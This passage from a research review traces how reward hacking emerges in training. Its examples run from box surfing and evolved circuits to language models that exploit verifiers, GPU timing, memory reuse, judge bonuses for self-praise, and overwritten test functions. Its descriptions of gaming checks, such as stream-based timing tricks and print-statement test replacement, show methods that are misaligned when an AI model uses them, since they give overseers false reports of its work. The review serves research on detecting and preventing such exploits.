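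If the physics engine were perfect, ramps would no longer pass through walls, because that exploit depends on an error in computing contact. Surfing would still work, because the designers chose to let agents push themselves in mid-air, and the engine correctly computes what follows from that choice. In their discussion, Baker and colleagues similarly list surfing under "inaccuracies" in the design of the environment and mention inaccuracies in the physics simulation separately.

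Whether the design choice counts as a mistake depends on the environment's purpose. Surfing is legal within the game and can be countered, and Baker and colleagues include it among their six strategies. But they also wanted to show that agents could learn skills grounded in physics, and a real robot could not move a box this way. For that purpose the design is flawed, and the obvious fix would be to switch off an agent's movement force whenever it leaves the ground. Instead, the published sequence of strategies includes the hiders' response, which was to lock the boxes.

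### When the later strategies fail to appear

Agents trained with smaller batches did not get as far through the sequence of strategies. A batch is the amount of experience used for one update, which Baker and colleagues count in chunks of ten steps. With batches of 32,000 chunks or more, agents reached ramp defence in roughly the same number of episodes, although training with larger batches took far fewer hours. With 8,000 or 16,000 chunks, agents never reached it within the episodes allowed.

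One possible reason is that small batches contain too few examples of rare successes. A batch of 64,000 chunks holds as many steps as about 2,700 agents take in a full game, while a batch of 8,000 holds about 330 agents' worth. If one agent in a thousand finds a useful trick, the larger batch contains 2.7 examples on average, but about seven in ten of the smaller batches contain none. Successes are just as common per game with smaller batches, but most updates include no example of the trick, so they don't reinforce it and may even undo part of what the agents learned from an earlier update. These comparisons only tested for ramp defence, so they don't show what batch size surfing requires.

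Progress also depended on random variation in rooms, objects and starting positions. When Baker and colleagues reduced it, the agents stalled at an earlier strategy. In a simpler version of the game, with a single room in one corner of the arena, they did not get beyond ramp defence. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages in this kind of arena, with one ramp and one box. The box starts inside the room and the hiders use it to block the door, so the seeker has no box to surf on.

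Agents discover strategies more slowly in a larger arena. *AutoDIME* attributes this to a lower chance of moving an object in a useful way by accident. When Mei and colleagues doubled the size of the playing area, agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock ramps with the same computing power.

### Has anyone reproduced surfing?

Mei and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They used the same environment, neural network and training settings, and one of them, Yi Wu, had also worked on the original. Their software reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI's. They report the first four strategies but no surfing. Their aim was to compare how quickly the two systems reached ramp defence, and surfing took more than three times as many episodes as ramp defence in the original run, so its absence isn't a failed replication.

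In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) gave their agents the ability to fly. The agents learned to run, chase and build forts. The researchers also discuss how hard it is to reproduce such strategies from the available documentation.

The evidence for surfing therefore still comes only from OpenAI, but from more than one setup. Baker and colleagues also trained a version in which each agent had its own network instead of sharing one, and these agents went through all six stages, although they needed more episodes.

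*AgentGarten* (October 2026) tried a one-against-one version with agents built on a pretrained model. The agents saw the arena through generated video, acted by writing short Python programs, and after each round of five games took notes on what they had learned. Hiders built shelters by round 4, and seekers used ramps to climb over walls by round 10, within about 50 games. The original agents needed about 100 million episodes to learn to use ramps.

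The researchers caution that this isn't a direct comparison of learning speed, since the pretrained model already knew about ramps and walls. They didn't report any surfing. Knowledge of the real world may help less with surfing than with ramps, because it suggests that someone standing on a box can't push it along. An agent without that knowledge has no reason to rule the move out.

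## What happened when evolution searched over circuits and programs?

Evolution can exploit unintended mechanics even without a simulator. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved electronic circuits directly on a chip and scored them with a measuring device. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) plots the scores and shows photographs of what the best circuits were doing at different stages. Later searches used language models to write programs, some of which exploited the code that tested them.

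### A circuit that evolved on a real chip

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, computes a simple logical function of them and passes signals on. Each candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the cells in this corner.

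The circuit's input was a square wave, which switches between two voltages, at either 1 or 10 kilohertz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock or external components, which would have made this easy. Its cells react within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves they had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

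The run started with 50 random strings. In each generation, the algorithm copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents selected by rank. On average, the best circuit had twice as many offspring as a mid-ranked one, and each offspring had an average of 2.7 random changes. Each circuit's five-second test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The run lasted two to three weeks.

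During each burst, an integrator added up the output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the average output for one tone and the average for the other. Thompson's earlier experiments, which failed, had only checked whether the output voltage was high enough to count as a logical 1. With the integrator, the score also reflected small improvements that the simpler test could not detect.

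The integrator also had a flaw that evolution could exploit. A circuit that connects its input directly to its output should score zero, because a square wave spends half its time high at any frequency. But the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones, so these useless circuits scored a little above zero. The search got stuck on them, probably because every better solution required more changes. Thompson solved this by scaling the two readings with constants that differ by about 0.7 percent.

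### What the best circuits did along the way

Thompson plotted the best and mean scores for all 5,000 generations. He also kept an oscilloscope connected to the output to display its voltage over time.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Mostly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Usually high for the 1 kHz tone, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
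| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

Most of these changes look like gradual refinement. But between generations 1,100 and 1,400 the population switched from a steady output for the 1 kHz tone to a messier solution that separated the two tones better. By generation 2,800 the output had also reversed and was high for the 10 kHz tone.

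The reversal shows how behaviour can jump without any jump in the score. The score depends only on the size of the voltage difference between the two tones, regardless of which tone produces the higher voltage. A circuit that reversed gradually would have passed through a point where the voltages were equal and its score was zero. The population probably reversed in one step, for example through a mutation that inverted the final signal. The reversal happened around generation 2,660, which Thompson singles out for its "interesting population dynamics", but he doesn't connect the two.

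Thompson and Paul Layzell later went back through the run and found the first circuit that responded to the input frequency at all. After each high pulse of the input, the circuit's output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. The circuit's immediate ancestor always oscillated at the slower rate. Researchers have rarely located a first occurrence after the fact.

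The two circuits have the same logic diagram. The mutations changed only details that should not matter, such as where a cell gets an input it doesn't use. Anyone monitoring the run by comparing logic diagrams would have seen no change when the crucial ability appeared.

### How the circuit depended on its chip

Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed to the final circuit's behaviour. Thompson identified them by forcing cells to constant values and checking whether the circuit still worked. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit became less reliable when he held them constant. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The later analysis found that all of them lay on or beside signal paths whose exact delays were crucial.

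The way the circuit measured time was even stranger. Its input stayed high for 50 microseconds with the fast tone and 500 with the slow one. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of each pulse, all the feedback loops settled into a fixed state, and no logic was active for the rest of the pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the circuit produced the right output for the pulse's length. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. Thompson and Layzell suspected that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

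The circuit worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At 43.0 and 23.5 degrees Celsius, the output for one of the tones sometimes switched briefly to the wrong voltage.

He also moved the final population to a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect. The population fully recovered after 100 more generations. The previously best circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

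Whether this is an exploit depends on the purpose of the test. Thompson wanted evolution to use the chip's physics freely, so he considered the circuit a success. An engineer who needs a design that works on every chip of the same model would call it an exploit. That engineer's clean reward would be the score on a different piece of silicon, and the 7 percent loss would measure how much of the original score depended on one corner of one chip.

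### Did the population keep changing while its score was flat?

Thompson also tracked how much the strings in the population differed from each other. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in 900 places on average, but the population had already converged on closely related strings before the score began to rise. This convergence would have been a poor warning of the rise, because a population like this would probably converge early whether or not the run succeeded. In a population of 50, copying alone removes about 2 percent of the variety per generation, even if no circuit is better than any other, though mutation restores some of it.

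The strings kept changing after they had converged. Thompson and his colleague Inman Harvey traced the population's path and found that it moved far through the space of possible strings while its members stayed closely related. They suggested that mutations with no effect on the score could be crucial because they let a population escape a dead end.

But a population can change a great deal without getting any closer to an improvement. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea (2001), in *Neutral Networks and Evolvability with Complex Genotype-Phenotype Mapping*, tested this on a different run, in which neural networks evolved to steer a robot towards a white triangle and away from a white square. The best score was flat from generation 100 to 477 and then rose sharply. Fluctuations during the plateau were no larger than those from testing a single network repeatedly, but the population still moved a significant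 distance through the space of possible networks.

The researchers took the best network from every generation and made 100,000 mutants of each. If the population had been approaching an improvement, the share of good mutants should have increased during the plateau. It fluctuated over short periods but generally stayed below half a percent and showed no long-term trend. The share of harmful mutations didn't change much either.

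Then they restarted evolution ten times from each of five saved populations. The median run took 1,522 generations to score perfectly and reliably when restarted from generation 100, and 1,597 when restarted from generation 477, one generation before the original run's score began to rise. The later population had no measurable head start, which suggests that the jump depended on a lucky mutation.

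The result conflicts with what Crutchfield and van Nimwegen found in simpler bit strings, which drifted to within one mutation of an improvement before each jump. Smith and colleagues suspect that drift may matter less when a mutation can alter several parts of a network at once or change its size, as it could in their experiment. They also studied only one run. The restarts from generation 477 took from 290 to more than 10,000 generations, so ten restarts per population could have revealed only a large difference.

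This is discouraging for anyone hoping to predict a jump. Measuring genetic change would have shown that the robot population was evolving, but testing 100,000 mutants per generation still gave no sign that a jump was near.

### The oscillator that became a radio

Thompson let evolution use a chip's physics, but Layzell's circuits also used equipment elsewhere in the laboratory. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The circuits consisted of ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. They were meant to oscillate at 25 kilohertz without the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing.

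Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation. This failed, because ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. He then rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution a starting point. For signals above 60 hertz, the new score was

score = a + k × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant and f is the average frequency in hertz. The ratio of lowest to highest frequency rewards a steady signal. The score rises smoothly as the frequency approaches the target. For example, a perfectly steady signal at 20 kilohertz would get 80 percent of the maximum for frequency.

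In 10 of 20 runs, evolution produced a real oscillator with a frequency within 1 percent of the target and a signal of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but the researchers saw on an oscilloscope that they were not oscillating stably. Their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

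Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. They connected to an open switch whose extremely high resistance made the circuit sensitive to very weak signals. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby.

The radio could pass as an oscillator because each test was short. The equipment took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, which is only 50 cycles at 25 kilohertz. Some of the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well, even though they drifted over longer periods.

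Bird and Layzell don't publish a fitness curve or report how many runs produced a radio or when the first one appeared. The exploit could have developed gradually at first, because a circuit scored higher as it amplified noise more strongly. But the frequency detector needed a signal of more than 10 millivolts, so a circuit whose output from a steady radio signal rose from 9 to 11 millivolts could have gained most of the points for frequency at once. In that case, signal strength would have risen slowly before the score jumped. The same slow rise could have come before a real oscillator, so it would not have identified the exploit.

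Other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as an electrical path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the researchers reloaded them, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the switches were set in the original order. Bird and Layzell think these circuits needed some starting condition, such as an electrical charge, that only the original order produced.

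In all these cases, someone had to notice a dependence that the score didn't measure. Bird and Layzell devoted a paper to the radio, but they wanted to explain how new senses can evolve, so they had less reason to reconstruct how the score changed.

They argue that evolving a radio in simulation would be practically impossible, because the programmer has to decide in advance which signals can reach the circuit. That limit applies within the simulated world, but a program can also affect the computer that runs the test. The tic-tac-toe network did this when it crashed its opponents by using up their memory. The risk is greater when evolution searches directly over programs.

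### Programs that a language model mutates

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, therefore uses a language model to write new versions. An evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best programs go back into the model's prompt as examples for the next attempt. AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can edit larger programs.

One of FunSearch's best-known results was a cap set, a collection of points on a grid with no three in a line. The set had 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A computer can check such a set exactly with whole numbers, which leaves no rounding error to exploit. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run for too long or return an invalid answer.

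Many geometry problems are harder to check. In late 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors reported on AlphaEvolve's performance on 67 mathematical problems. They described a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the verifier instead of finding real solutions. One cause was that a verifier can check a continuous condition at only a limited number of points, so a solution can satisfy it at those points and violate it in between.

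A small numerical tolerance can greatly inflate a program's score, as this invented example shows. Suppose a program has to place 100 points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 unit apart. Computers round most coordinates, so the evaluator accepts any distance within a millionth of 1. The program can put 50 points in a tiny cluster and the other 50 in a second tiny cluster 1 unit away. If the clusters are small enough, all 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs between them count.

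The true number must be much lower. Points at distance 1 from a given point lie on a circle around it, and two such circles cross at most twice, so two points can share at most two neighbours at distance 1. In the false solution, any two points in the same cluster share 50.

This exploit could still develop gradually. If a point has six partners at distance 1, placing another point almost on top of it adds six more pairs to the score. Each copy means that copying a point in the opposite cluster adds more pairs, so the score would climb faster and faster. Anyone who plotted the distances between neighbouring points would see the nearly identical points accumulating long before the score reached an impossible value.

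### False speed-ups in GPU code

The same kind of search can be used to speed up programs. It usually works on kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), and scores each new kernel by how many times faster it is than a standard one. The evaluator has to check that the answer is right and measure how long it took to compute, and search systems have exploited faults in both steps.

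In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search. The company reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Within days, outside users tested the code and found that one kernel, claimed to be about 150 times faster than the standard version, was about three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

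A memory exploit of this kind can work because a computer doesn't usually erase memory after a program finishes with it. Suppose the evaluator computes the correct answer and then releases the memory that holds it. If the new kernel receives the same memory for its output, the correct answer is already there. The kernel runs faster as it skips more of the computation, and it can skip all of it and still return the correct answer.

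CUDA-L1, released by DeepReinforce in July 2025, trained a language model with reinforcement learning to speed up the 250 tasks in a benchmark called KernelBench. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but the evaluator timed only the main one. The model learned to move work into extra streams, so the clock stopped before the work was finished. The researchers found that 82 of the 250 kernels used this trick, which produced an apparent speed-up of about 18 times. They fixed the evaluator by making the clock wait for every stream.

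The model also found other shortcuts, such as returning a stored result instead of recomputing it. The reported average speed-up was 17.7 times in the first version of the paper and 3.12 times in a later version. The median in the later version was 1.42, so a minority of kernels still account for much of the average gain.

No published curve is known to show when either system first used its exploit. The timing trick could make a gradual change look abrupt, though. If a kernel hides a share m of its running time from the clock and is otherwise unchanged, its apparent speed-up is

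speed-up = 1 / (1 − m)

| Share of the running time hidden | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Hiding half of the work doubles the apparent speed, while hiding 99 percent instead of 90 raises the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. A plot of running time on the main stream would fall steadily, but a plot of the speed-up would stay low for most of the search and rise sharply at the end.

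A language model may also skip the gradual stage. Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models have not removed the older kinds of failure and can make them worse. One possible reason is that these models were trained on a lot of code that uses extra streams or stores results for later. A model can write all the lines an exploit needs in a single edit, whereas Thompson's algorithm changed an average of 2.7 bits at a time. An exploit that would take random mutation many unlikely steps may therefore appear complete in the first program that uses it.

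## How abrupt is the change when exploit use is measured directly?

In recent experiments that train language models by reinforcement learning, researchers often know the exploit in advance because they planted it or deliberately left it open. They can count how often the model uses it at each step and plot that count beside the reward. (A step is one update of the model, often after a hundred or more answers.) In several of these runs, models used the exploit long before it became dominant. The rise to dominance took anywhere from a few dozen steps to well over a hundred.

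### Logging the exploit separately

Suppose a model is trained to write programs, and its proxy reward is the share of an incomplete set of tests that each program passes. The clean reward is the share it passes of a complete set not used in training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, count a program as an exploit if it passes at least 80 percent of the incomplete tests but less than 10 percent of the complete ones.

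Some researchers log only the reward gap, the average proxy reward minus the average clean reward. This is easier, but honest mistakes that the proxy rewards also widen the gap. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems, each with an exploitable checker and a secure one. In one training run, many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker missed.

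A percentage can also mislead if its base is unclear. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models on automatically checked answers, using five seeds, and reported that the "hacked share" rose from 56.2 to 97.8 percent. The paper's other figures show that this is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Answers that were wrong but accepted rose from 39 to 97 percent of all answers.

### Six exploits planted in a judge

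The most detailed measurements of onset come from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Xuekang Wang and colleagues. In rubric-based training, a second language model, the judge, scores each answer against a list of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and on HealthBench, which consists of medical questions.

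One judge gave each answer a clean reward between 0 and 1. Another looked for a single planted feature and paid a bonus if it found one:

proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The feature was a set of favoured words, a rigid format, a warm tone or praise of the model's own answer. These four features and two sets of tasks made eight settings, and the exploit took over in six of them. In the other two, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the proxy and clean rewards stayed close together throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features too rarely to learn from them in the time available.

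Under the formula, the average reward gap is half the share of answers that earned the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five earned it.

The researchers dated the onset using two signals: the gap and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 for the gap and 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent for the share. For each of the 12 pairs of thresholds, they found the first step at which both signals, averaged over five steps, met their thresholds. They took the most common result as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

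The signal from top-scoring answers exaggerates how common the exploit is. An answer counted only if its proxy reward was at least 0.99, so one with a clean reward of 0.6 needed the bonus to qualify. Also requiring a reward gap guards against this, because the gap is measured over all answers.

| Exploit | Tasks | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
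| Favoured words | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Favoured words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Rigid format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In four of the six runs, the choice of thresholds moved the onset by at most 14 steps. The format exploit took 142 steps to cross the same thresholds, so a single onset step describes it poorly.

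### Why some exploits took over early

Wang and colleagues explain the order with the odds ratio in the last column, which they calculated from the first 60 steps. It compares the odds that a successful answer contains the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does, where success means a clean reward above 0.5. On VerInstruct, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, so a feature that tends to accompany good answers spreads with them, while a feature more typical of bad answers first has to overcome that association.

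The order fits this explanation perfectly within each set of tasks, but each set has only three exploits. The researchers also repeated two of the settings with other bonuses and concluded that the relationship still held. Their figures, however, point the other way when the two settings are compared:

| Bonus | Favoured words on HealthBench: odds ratio, onset | Format on VerInstruct: odds ratio, onset |
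|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79, step 133 | 0.88, step 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91, step 91 | 0.86, step 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87, step 70 | 0.95, step 262 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the exploit with the lower ratio took over much earlier, although it should have taken over later. The ratio may be comparable only within one set of tasks. It also changes with the number of steps measured. For the format exploit at a bonus of 0.5, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

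The odds ratios are all above zero, which is possible only if some successful answers in the first 60 steps contained the feature. All six exploits had therefore occurred by step 60, including the self-praise that took over only after step 460. During the 400 steps in between, the model was already using self-praise, but too rarely for it to count as established.

### How fast they spread

Once the favoured words caught on in HealthBench, the share of answers containing them rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. The odds grew by about 10 percent per step, much slower than the doubling in the invented example of the S-shaped curve, but the rise would still look like a jump on a plot of 500 steps.

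Doubling the bonus to 1.0 made the rise start earlier, but the rise still took about as long, at 20 steps. Cutting the bonus to 0.3 lengthened the rise to 29 steps.

The format exploit took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the bonus. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, 300 times. It produced the favoured words every time, the warm tone in 98.7 percent of trials and self-praise in 95 percent, but the format in only 66 percent. The format probably spread slowly because the model had to learn to produce it reliably before it could use it everywhere.

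(By this measure the format had reached 20 percent at step 171, well before its official onset at step 301. The two figures come from different ways of smoothing and counting, and they show how far an onset date can depend on the rule behind it.)

After the onsets, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean reward levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. With the self-praise bonus it ended at 36.1, below its starting score. With the bonuses for words and tone it ended at 44.4 and 43.2, so those exploits cancelled most of the gain from training but did not push the score below where it started.

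The clean reward also came from a language model, so it could have had faults. When two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. An error of that size doesn't affect the reward gap, because both rewards include the same clean score, but it makes small changes in the clean curve hard to interpret.

### Finding the onset from ordinary logs

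Most training teams don't have a planted bonus to track, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a detector could work out when a shortcut began to spread using only the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores. Their own detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears and then narrows down when that started.

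They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that judged each of 16 evenly spaced steps separately, reading three answers per step, including the model's written reasoning.

| Detector | Exploits detected, out of 6 | Total error in steps | Total distance outside the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 120 | 11 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 198 | 80 |
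| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 6 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 6 | 420 | 329 |
| Simple monitor | 3 | 217 | 172 |
| Simple monitor with proxy scores | 3 | 300 | 255 |

The totals for the simple monitors cover only the three exploits they detected. Both simple monitors and the other Qwen3.5-plus rows used the same underlying model, so the search method made a large difference. Seeing the proxy scores didn't help the simple monitor. Its estimates also varied by roughly 160 steps across repeated tests, compared with about 8 for RHDA.

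Most of RHDA's error came from the format exploit, which it placed 82 steps after the reference onset but still inside the range. Claude Code with Opus placed the same exploit at step 121, 180 steps too early. That error may be smaller than it looks, because the format was already fairly common by step 171.

These results are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work during training. RHDA analyzed finished logs, so it could compare the start of an exploit with what came later. The researchers also tested the detectors only on the six runs with a takeover and left out the two without one, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

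An observer can easily mistake the point at which they notice an exploit for the point at which it began. In one early trial, a version of the agent built on another model looked at little more than the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run with favoured words. It recognised the exploit but dated its onset to step 631, the end of the log, which was more than 500 steps too late.

### An agent that stopped working on the problem

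Agents that fix software bugs usually train inside containers, which hold a runnable copy of a project and its tests. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the running code with two language models. One predicts what each command would print. The other predicts the test results when the agent submits its fix, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. As in the learned Doom game, this simulator's faults are wrong predictions.

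In the main training run, the reward model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while in a comparison run it gave the verdict directly. In a separate test, reasoning first raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8 to 71.2 percent.

Sun and colleagues plot the average reward and the average number of turns per attempt together. In the main run, the reward rose steadily while the number of turns fell gently, as expected of an agent that is becoming more efficient. In the comparison run, the number of turns collapsed after step 20 because the agent had learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the reward model accepted. Each step included four attempts on each of 32 problems, so the collapse began after about 2,560 attempts.

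Reward rises when the reward model accepts bad fixes, just as it does when the fixes are good, so the reward curve could not have distinguished the two runs. Attempts got shorter in both runs, so the length curve could distinguish them only because it fell so steeply in one of them.

Length is still an indirect sign of exploit use. The plot doesn't include the clean reward, which would be the share of fixes that pass the real tests. The main run does have a check at the end of training, when the agent's success rate on real tests had risen from 52.0 to 55.0 percent. The agent improved even though its reward model was wrong about a quarter of the time when the researchers tested it on other attempts. So a simulator can make many errors without an exploit taking over, presumably if the errors are hard to produce on demand.

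### Honest rewards and the shape of the curve

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small language models overwrite the function that tested their programs, but never told them to. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. Each model went through the same three phases with all five seeds:

1. From the very first step, many answers replaced the test function. Most of them failed, because the new function contained real tests that the model's own program didn't pass.
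2. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models went back to trying to solve the problems.
3. After about step 25, they replaced the function again, this time with print statements that cannot fail.

After 200 steps, the exploit rate on new problems was 99.9 percent for Phi-4-mini and 78.9 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

Wu and Tang call the first phase "failed hacking", which is debatable, because programmers routinely write tests for their own code. The shape of the curve depends on which behavior counts as hacking. A plot of all replaced test functions would start high, dip and rise again, while a plot of successful cheating would stay low and then rise sharply.

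The proxy reward could also jump sharply if the model began to cheat. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without access to the test function, it solved 15.2 percent of new problems. A model that solves problems at that rate without cheating earns at most 0.5 + 3 × 0.152, or about 0.96 points per answer, whereas a successful cheat earns 3.5.

Two further experiments tested whether the shortage of honest rewards caused the return to cheating. In the first, which used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never entered the third phase, although the weaker Llama model still did. The second limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to cheating. This is good evidence that when cheating takes over depends on how much reward honest solutions bring, and not only on how easy the exploit is to find.

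Beigi and colleagues trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on tests with three known holes, in a setup where honest solutions earned more reward than exploits. One hole let the model return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. An example in the paper shows the model using this trick at step 40, but the exploit rate didn't stay above 25 percent until about step 164. It reached 40 percent around step 180 and levelled off near 65 percent.

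The share of answers that passed the incomplete tests climbed to 86 percent, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. Before outright cheating became common, the model produced more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones, so the clean reward began to fall about 60 steps before the exploit counted as established.

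If a model's answers already pass the incomplete tests, replacing them with an exploit adds little to the proxy reward, so the exploit can take over with almost no visible change in that reward. The same exploit would make the reward jump in a model that earns almost nothing without it. However, the curves from this experiment are averages over runs, so exploit use may have risen more steeply in individual runs.

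### The runs side by side

| Run | Steps before onset | How fast the exploit spread | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured words on HealthBench | 91 | 20% to 60% in 18 steps | Kept climbing |
| Format on VerInstruct | 301 | 20% to 30% in 140 steps | Kept climbing |
| Sun and colleagues, weaker reward model | About 20 | Not measured | Paid for invalid fixes |
| Wu and Tang, two models | About 25 | Not measured | Low at first, then high |
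| Beigi and colleagues | About 164 | 25% to 40% in about 16 steps | Climbed to 86% |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | None, already at 39% | 39% to 97% in 20 steps | Rose from 69.5% to 99.4% |
| EleutherAI | No takeover | Gap grew a fifth as fast as the reward | Rose |

The onsets are only roughly comparable, because each group defined onset differently. For example, if Beigi and colleagues had defined it as the point where half of all answers were exploits, their onset would have come after step 180 instead of at step 164.

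### What carries over to physics simulators

The time simulated agents take to find an exploit doesn't predict how long a language model will take, because the language model may already know the exploit before training starts. Wu and Tang's models replaced the test function at the first step and had a working exploit after about 6,400 answers. The hide-and-seek agents, which started with no prior knowledge, needed about 380 million episodes before they surfed on boxes.

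In a November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, Anthropic deliberately gave its model this head start by first training it on documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. It then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments where those tricks worked, and tracked the exploit rate alongside tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. Scores on those tests rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. An exploit-rate curve from this kind of training can show how a known exploit spreads, but not how long the model would have taken to find it unaided.

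A model that knows about an exploit may not use it. EleutherAI put hints about the exploits into its problem descriptions, yet Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, on examples of cheating and tested them on kinds of exploit that the examples hadn't covered. When asked to cheat, both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 percent.

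A tendency to cheat can also carry over from a different task. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning on one task raised Qwen3-8B's cheating rate on a separate coding benchmark from 3 to 17 percent. An agent that controls a simulated body has no comparable habits or examples to draw on unless it is built on a pretrained model.

The gap between an exploit first appearing and becoming dominant probably carries over, since it arises from how training reinforces rare behaviour. The effect of rewards earned without the exploit probably carries over too. A robot that already walks well gains less from a physics bug than one that keeps falling over, so its use of the bug should spread more slowly and change its score less.

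The format exploit may be the best guide to how physics exploits spread. Triggering a collision error or riding a box takes precise control, and an agent that has done it once may need a lot of practice to do it reliably. Even the final Q\*bert network triggered its bug in only 8 of 30 games. Physics exploits that need this much control should spread more gradually than a favoured word, which a language model can add to any answer.

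Exploit counts are harder to apply to other experiments because most of these researchers knew what to count before they started, unlike the team that discovered box surfing. A clean reward doesn't require knowing the exploit in advance. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the complete tests would have exposed a fourth hole as readily as the three the researchers knew about.

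## Did any signal come before the discovery, and can discovery be predicted?

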